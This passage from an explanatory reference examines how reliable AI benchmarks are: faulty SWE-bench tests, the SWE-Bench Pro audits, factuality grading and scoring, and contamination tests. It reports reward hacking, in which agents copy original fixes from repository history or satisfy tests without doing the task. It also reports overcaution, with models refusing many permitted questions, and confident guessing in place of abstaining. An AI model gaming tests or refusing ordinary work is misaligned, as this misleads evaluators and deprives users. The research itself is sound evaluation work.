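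- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. For the SymPy task, the test calls `kernS` on the expression from the report and checks that it returns the right result.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed both before and after the fix. They are regression tests, which check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. A typical task has about 50 of them.

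The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. Even a small fix can require a long search, because the average repository has 438,000 lines of code and the average gold patch adds or removes 33 lines. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

This construction makes it easy to turn thousands of real repairs into marked tasks, but it uses the tests for a purpose they were not written for. A developer who adds tests to a pull request already knows how the fix works and wants to make sure that it keeps working. SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge every other possible fix.

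### How 1,699 problems became 500

Some of the tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intentional. The hidden test required the function to issue a specifically worded warning that the setting was out of use and would be removed in a later version. The developers had agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model could not see. A model that reasonably responded to the report by making the setting work would fail.

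OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 experienced Python developers review a random sample of 1,699 problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. The most severe of the three ratings counted for each criterion, and a problem was removed if it scored 2 or 3 on either criterion. Developers could also report any other major fault, such as tests that were easy to game.

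The review flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many had both faults, and the review removed 68.3% in total, leaving about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and drawing the rest at random.

OpenAI acknowledges that the review probably discarded some fair problems, since a single objection was enough to remove one. The set also became easier, with fewer than 10% of its tasks estimated to take more than an hour. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it and 16% on the original benchmark. But scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing tasks that no model could fairly solve.

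### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

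They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the description didn't specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The tests for the problem pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and one of its components, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable should hold, and asked for a variable with the hint `str` to appear in the diagram as a string. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing that function by name. If a model writes an equally good helper but names it `read_type_hint`, the import fails before any test in the file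 runs, and the model is marked as failing even if its diagrams are correct.

In sympy-18199, the tests check for more than the task description asks. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and a given number *a* leave the same remainder after division by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in the issue's example of *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The description covers only this bug, which a model can fix by adding a check for that case. But the original pull request resolved three issues at once, and among other changes it extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

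The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that o3 had trouble with. The engineers therefore found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The share for the whole benchmark may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Those problems' tests can't be impossible to pass, since o3 passed them consistently, but they may be weak enough to accept wrong solutions. An audit that starts from a model's failures is poorly suited to finding such tests.

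A fault rate of 16% makes little difference when models score 30% or 50%, since many sound problems remain unsolved. It matters a great deal near the top, because no model could score above 83.6% if the 82 problems really were impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because of these faults and partly because the leading models it tested had memorised details of some of the original fixes. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

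### SWE-Bench Pro and its audits

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid several of these problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are being kept private to check for overfitting later, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. The tasks also require bigger changes. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines.

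To prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551, people added a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests expect. They also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. These changes make the marking fairer but the tasks less realistic, because programmers often have to find out the requirements themselves. Deng and colleagues state that their main results measure how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one.

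Even with these precautions, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only a few months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from differences in how evaluators ran the models, since Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. OpenAI then audited the public tasks, using an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of these tasks, AI agents explored each repository and ran its tests several times before a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that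 about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

These percentages refer to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter.

Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, including tests that enforced unstated details and descriptions that left out something the tests required. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instruction would fail. OpenAI also found tests with low coverage, which pass incomplete solutions. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the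 agents judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%.

An independent audit of the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure of 30% is consistent with this because it also includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which are broken but easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent audit's range.

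Weak tests may be more common than either of these audits suggests. Another independent reviewer, who used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most frequent fault. In one task, users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address. The reviewer also found a task that a solution could pass only if its filter for "is not one of" gave the same results as "is one of", because the developers had made that mistake in the original code and corrected it only later.

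### How a score can exceed 70% when 30% of the tasks are broken

R&D World (2026), which compiled figures from the developers' own documents, lists a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%. The same model scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, where the limit would be 83.6% if all 82 faulty problems were impossible.

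A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which leaves at most 482 sound ones. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents counted only 200 broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56.

False passes account for part of this. The engineers found low-coverage tests in 9.4% of tasks, or about 69, and a model could pass all of these with incomplete solutions. That still leaves at least 36 of the 105. The agents counted about 30 such tasks, which leaves at least 26 of the 56. In these remaining cases, the model passed even though the description was misleading or incomplete, or the tests were too strict.

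A model can pass tests that check for something the problem description leaves out if it learned the requirement in training. In a problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests of SWE-bench Verified require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of Django. This was one of 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Some agents have also found the original fix in the repository's history, so *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific model, altered SWE-Bench Pro's environment before using it.

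A model can, however, pass an over-strict test without having memorised the fix. A capable programmer may guess from the surrounding code what the maintainers would call a new function, and OpenAI allows that some models could arrive at `get_annotation` this way. The score is the same whether the model guessed well or remembered the fix. Either way, some of the difference between models near the top of these benchmarks comes from how well they anticipate unstated requirements.

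### Coding benchmarks in use in late 2026

Evaluators have largely moved to newer benchmarks for comparing the leading models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, because some agents had copied fixes from the project history. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

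A newer model can score higher than an older one on one coding benchmark and lower on another. In its own runs, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 37% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but 68% on DeepSWE, compared with 72% for Sol. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it reported scores of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026).

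Terminal-Bench 4.0 still leaves room for improvement, but the best agent on version 2.1 had reached 87.4% by early September, according to Harbor's official leaderboard, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. *Intern-S2-Preview* still reported SWE-Bench Pro results in August, along with results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the same method to 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists two coding benchmarks for its general index of model ability, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, and classes LiveCodeBench as a legacy evaluation. FrontierCode has 132 private tasks that involve changing open-source repositories. It marks each change using tests and a list of criteria that a language model applies to the code, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. The criteria can catch poor work that the tests miss, which makes the marking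 closer to a maintainer's review. But part of the mark then depends on a model's judgement, which the original coding benchmarks avoided by running the code.

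## How are factual answers checked against sources?

A benchmark of factual answers needs a source to check them against, such as a short reference answer, a document supplied with the question or a collection of web pages. Models can word the same fact in many ways, so a grading model usually checks the answers. The scoring rule also matters, because a model without the right answer can either guess or decline to answer.

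### Short questions with one agreed answer

SimpleQA tests which facts a model can recall without web access. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. A writer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of their law firm would both be right. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong.

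In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The grading model receives the reply and the reference and assigns one of three grades. A reply that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals is correct, although an exact text comparison would reject it. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it contradicts the reference, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

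Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some have two right answers, such as one about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, which was shown in both 2014 and 2015. For others, reputable sources disagree on the answer, such as the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

The set was also repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and resolving conflicts between sources. It also added acceptable ranges to many numerical answers. For example, the original answer to a question about UN Volunteers was 8,282, and the grading model had rejected a reply of 8,333. The new answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. These ranges alone raised the score of Google's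 Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. Some ranges are generous, such as the one for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which allows errors of more than 100,000.

When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it may be unfair to those models and closely related ones. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the revised set than on the original, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while the average over all models hardly changed. Models with search tools answer nearly all questions correctly, so the benchmark is useful only as a test of memory.

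### Answers that must follow a supplied document

In many uses a model doesn't need to remember facts, because the user supplies them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request, and usually an instruction to rely only on the document.

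Suppose the document is a company's financial report and the user wants to know why revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply passes only if the document supports every factual claim, so a single invented reason makes it fail. A model could avoid that risk by replying that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue. That reply is supported but useless, so the grading models also decide whether the reply addresses the request. Disqualifying evasive replies lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models.

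FACTS Grounding tests whether the supplied document supports a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. The instructions for one of the grading models include a toy document that states only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. The claim that bananas are cheaper than apples is unsupported because the document doesn't mention prices, even though it is true in many shops. The claim that apples are red is supported, even though many apples are green. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls conflicts with what is known about the world factuality errors, and conflicts with the supplied text or instructions faithfulness errors. FACTS Grounding measures only faithfulness, so a model that does well on it will also repeat any mistakes in the financial report.

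### Questions that need a search

A third design lets the model look for its own sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a search test of this kind, alongside FACTS Grounding and tests of memory and questions about images. In one search question, the model must name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. It has to identify the creator, find the films he wrote and compare their release dates. The reference answer is *Grave of the Vampire*, and the grading model checks only whether the final reply agrees with it, so a model that remembered or guessed the film would get the same mark as one that found it. To make such answers less likely, Cheng and colleagues removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Every model uses the same search engine, because a better engine could raise a model's score.

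BrowseComp requires much longer searches. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to check. They confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. Running an agent on the full set is expensive, so the same paper uses only 120 questions, 60 for developing an agent and 60 for testing it. At that test size, a score of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points.

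The live web also makes BrowseComp scores hard to repeat. Search results change, pages disappear, and an agent may find the benchmark's answers online. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) therefore replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. It has 830 of BrowseComp's questions and 100,195 documents, according to *CORE* (2026). People verified the documents that support the answers, and the rest include "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't contain the answer. Because the supporting documents are labeled, an evaluator can tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it and misread it.

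Two BrowseComp-Plus scores may involve different search tools even though the document collection is fixed. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, compares agents that use a conventional search index with agents that search the same files through terminal commands. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. *CORE* includes a harder variant with about 553 million documents, which keeps only questions for which those documents support every step. Small models struggle even with the smaller collection. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer exactly on 4.4% of the questions before extra training and 7.7% afterwards.

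### Splitting a long answer into claims

FACTS Grounding gives the same mark to a reply with one unsupported claim and a reply with twenty. *FActScore* (2023) instead measures the share of claims supported by a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. A language model first splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The verifier then checks each statement against the source.

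Suppose a model writes, "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician who was born in London in 1815 and died in Paris in 1852." This sentence contains six claims: her nationality, her profession, and the place and year of her birth and of her death. Her encyclopedia entry supports all of them except the place of death, which was London, so the factual precision is 5/6, or about 83%. A benchmark score is the average precision over all the model's texts, leaving out refusals.

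*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the calculation: there is no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Nixon's retirement date shows how the last assumption can fail. Equal weighting is also questionable, since a wrong place of death counts as much as a wrong profession.

Precision alone favours short answers. If the model had written only that Lovelace was a mathematician, it would have scored 100%. SAFE, a method that a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2024, addresses this by also measuring recall. The evaluator chooses the number of facts, *K*, that a good answer should contain, and recall is the number of supported facts divided by *K*, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. With *K* = 10, the longer sentence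 has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.63. The one-claim answer has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.18.

SAFE checks claims against Google Search results instead of a fixed source such as an encyclopedia. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with "Ada Lovelace". It then runs several searches and decides whether the results support the claim. Search covers subjects that an encyclopedia omits, but the verdict depends on what the search engine returns that day.

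### How often grading models are wrong

Grading models are fairly reliable on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grading model on only two. In another check, a third person answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and the grading model rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them by mistake. The false-fail rate was under 2%, but false fails made up 27% of the recorded errors. They therefore matter more as a model's score approaches 100%.

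Judging a long reply against a long document is much harder. Jacovi and colleagues compared three grading models with human labels on about 400 replies. Cheng and colleagues later tested newer models on 320 replies and chose two of them for the second version of FACTS Grounding. The table shows the chosen models' error rates. The rates for the second version were calculated from the models' reported precision and recall.

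| Grading model | Version | False passes, as a share of unsupported replies | False fails, as a share of supported replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32% | 27% |

These rates are imprecise because each test had fewer than 70 unsupported replies, but they are high enough to make real differences between models look smaller. On average, the two graders in version 2 pass 42% of unsupported replies and fail 22% of supported ones. If those rates held for every model, a model with 70% of its replies fully supported would score about 67%, and one with 80% would score about 71%, so a real gain of 10 points would appear as less than 4.

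Overall agreement hides this problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 87% of the replies in the first test. But people had judged more than 80% of those replies to be supported, so a grader that passed every reply would have had almost as high an agreement rate.

FACTS Grounding averages the scores from its grading models, mainly to limit favouritism. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own replies 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. If only one of three graders has that bias, averaging cuts its effect to about 1%. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the graders share, and a single grader's mistake still affects the score, whereas a majority vote would overrule it. The first version disqualified a reply as evasive only if all three graders agreed. Cheng and colleagues use a single grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their memory test, and average three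 of its verdicts on each reply. A mixed panel of Google, OpenAI and xAI models ranked the tested models in the same order as Gemini did.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a probability *q* of being right. Under plain accuracy, the answer has an expected score of *q* and an abstention scores 0, so any guess with a chance of success is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, the expected score is

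*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*,

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Haas and colleagues' results on SimpleQA Verified show how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 23.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Mini 17.3%. But o4-mini attempted almost every question and got 73.5% wrong, while GPT-5 Mini abstained on most and got 23.1% of all questions wrong. With a penalty of 1, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage correct, o4-mini would score −50.5 and GPT-5 Mini −5.8.

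SimpleQA's main measure, the F-score, only partly corrects for guessing. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *N* questions, *A* attempts and *c* correct answers, this simplifies to 2*c*/(*N* + *A*). One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5 Mini's F-score was 24.6%, so one more guess with more than about a 12% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

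In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy-only scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so a method that made a model better at admitting when it doesn't know could appear to make the model worse. Adding a few separate hallucination tests would not change this, so the researchers want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and state the penalty in the prompt.

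The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the scoring rules cause. Developers also have reasons to make models cautious, and some do. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 66% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, although Anthropic's models are tested on the same popular benchmarks as other developers' models.

In 2026 the same researchers published a test of their proposal in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a safeguard in which a model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With the usual prompt, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 5 to 28 points out of 100 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. When the prompt stated that penalty, GPT-5 scored 18 without the safeguard and 30 with it. Stating the penalty therefore changed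 the model's behaviour, but not enough to make the safeguard unnecessary. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models tested scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models are told to answer only if they are confident. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with partly correct answers and abstentions counting as zero. At launch, GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but about 49% wrongly, for an index of around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% correctly. A model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 37.

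The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. In April 2026, according to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% and had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore got about 37% of all questions wrong (86% of the remaining 43%). On the original index it would score about 20, far above the leader at launch, even though it rarely abstained.

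Artificial Analysis now uses a 3,000-question version in its general index of model ability, where accuracy is worth up to 10 points and avoiding hallucination up to 5. GPT-5.5 would earn 5.7 + 0.7 = 6.4 points. A model with 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate would earn 5 + 3.5 = 8.5.

### Do the leaders in mathematics and code also lead here?

Models that score well in mathematics sometimes recall facts well too, but a high mathematics score doesn't reliably predict how much a model remembers. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast scored almost the same in the 2025 MathArena contests, but Cheng and colleagues' December 2025 results show a clear gap between them in factual recall.

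| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |

Grok 4 Fast scored 43 points below Grok 4 on memory but only 8 points below it on search, where it could look up what it didn't know. GPT-5 had the best average in those mathematics contests but scored about 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro on memory. Google built this test and a Gemini model marks it, which might favour Gemini. However, OpenAI researchers found a similar gap in the *Nature* experiment, where Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA correctly and GPT-5 answered 49%.

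Gains on one factual test also don't always carry over to others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on memory and 20 points higher on search, but 5 points lower on keeping its answers within a supplied document.

It is even harder to predict from a model's other scores whether it will abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues compared their index, AA-Omniscience, with Artificial Analysis' general index, which then included contest mathematics and several coding benchmarks. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on the general index but well on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5, a more recent model, powered the coding agent that led Artificial Analysis' comparison in June 2026 and had already set the accuracy record on AA-Omniscience.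 But when it didn't answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

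## Does a high score show that the model solved the problems?

A passing mark shows that a model solved a problem only if the model had no easier way to pass. The model may have recalled the answer from training data that included the problem and its solution. An agent with tools may have looked the answer up during the test. Or the model may have satisfied the verifier without doing the task, for instance by submitting a program that stores the outputs the tests expect instead of computing them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, defines reward hacking as obtaining a reward without accomplishing the intended task. Many researchers also use the term for looking up answers.

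Agents look things up and tamper with tests through commands, which an evaluator can record and read. Recall leaves no such record, so researchers have to infer it from patterns in a model's scores or from what the model can recite.

### Newly written problems

A model that has memorised part of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, should do worse on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

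The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The writers produced 2,108 problems with about as many steps as those in GSM8K. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem whose two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

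The largest drop that Zhang and colleagues found on the new problems was 8%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points between sets of this size. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Most of the models tested are now obsolete.

Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drops. But a drop alone doesn't prove memorisation, because a developer may have tuned a model to GSM8K's style without training on the test problems.

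Even the models with large drops could solve some of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed GSM8K from the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

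### Changed names and numbers

Altering existing problems takes less work. In the pencil problem from the start of this reference, the answer is still 39 if Maya is renamed Lena, but it changes to 51 if each box holds 15 pencils instead of 12. A model that had memorised "39" would still be right after the name change, but would get the problem wrong once the number of pencils changed.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. A harder version added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average.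 The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looked. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models, accounting for the fact that variants of the same problem are not independent. Only eight models did significantly worse on the variants. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of those cases. For five of the eight, the drop was not significant under any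 of four other prompt formats.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems that contain irrelevant remarks. Those problems may also measure something other than reasoning. Word problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a model could take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out of the count.

Newer models do much better on altered problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 GSM8K problems and found that only GPT-4o mini, the weakest model it discusses, collapsed when the problems included irrelevant material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models scored zero on some altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it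 often refused to answer. An evaluator who didn't read the replies could have mistaken these refusals for failures of reasoning.

Altered problems are also no longer reliably new to models once they are public. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that GSM-Symbolic was available before February 2025, when Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends. A good score from that model may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the variants.

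### Completing a problem from its opening words

A more direct test for memorisation is to show a model part of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. One problem begins, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B made up a different question.

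When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. The table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
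| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have trained on them. When scores are compared before and after a training cutoff, as in LiveCodeBench, a drop could also mean that the later problems are harder. Difficulty matters less here, because completing a problem's text doesn't require solving it.

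However, a model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen if it is shown enough of the text. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each problem, even Llama 3.1-8B completed 3 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly, although it too was released before that contest.

These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500 in training. They don't show how many of its answers came from memory, since a model could recall a question and then work out the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore also generated new arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5 solved some of these, but its accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased. They concluded that contamination had also misled researchers who found that Qwen2.5 improved even when trained with random rewards.

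### Questioning models about SWE-bench

In February 2026, as part of the same audit that found the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to draw out what other models remembered about the tasks. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, tests and the developer's fix. It then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, changing its approach based on their replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

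Each of the three models reproduced some fixes or task descriptions, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It replied with details of the description, which concerned a fault in how Django checks usernames, and with the developer's fix, including the line numbers. The ID reveals nothing about the fault, so the model must have remembered it.
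- GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the developer's exact condition, which also covers a missing password. A good programmer might have guessed this from the hint.
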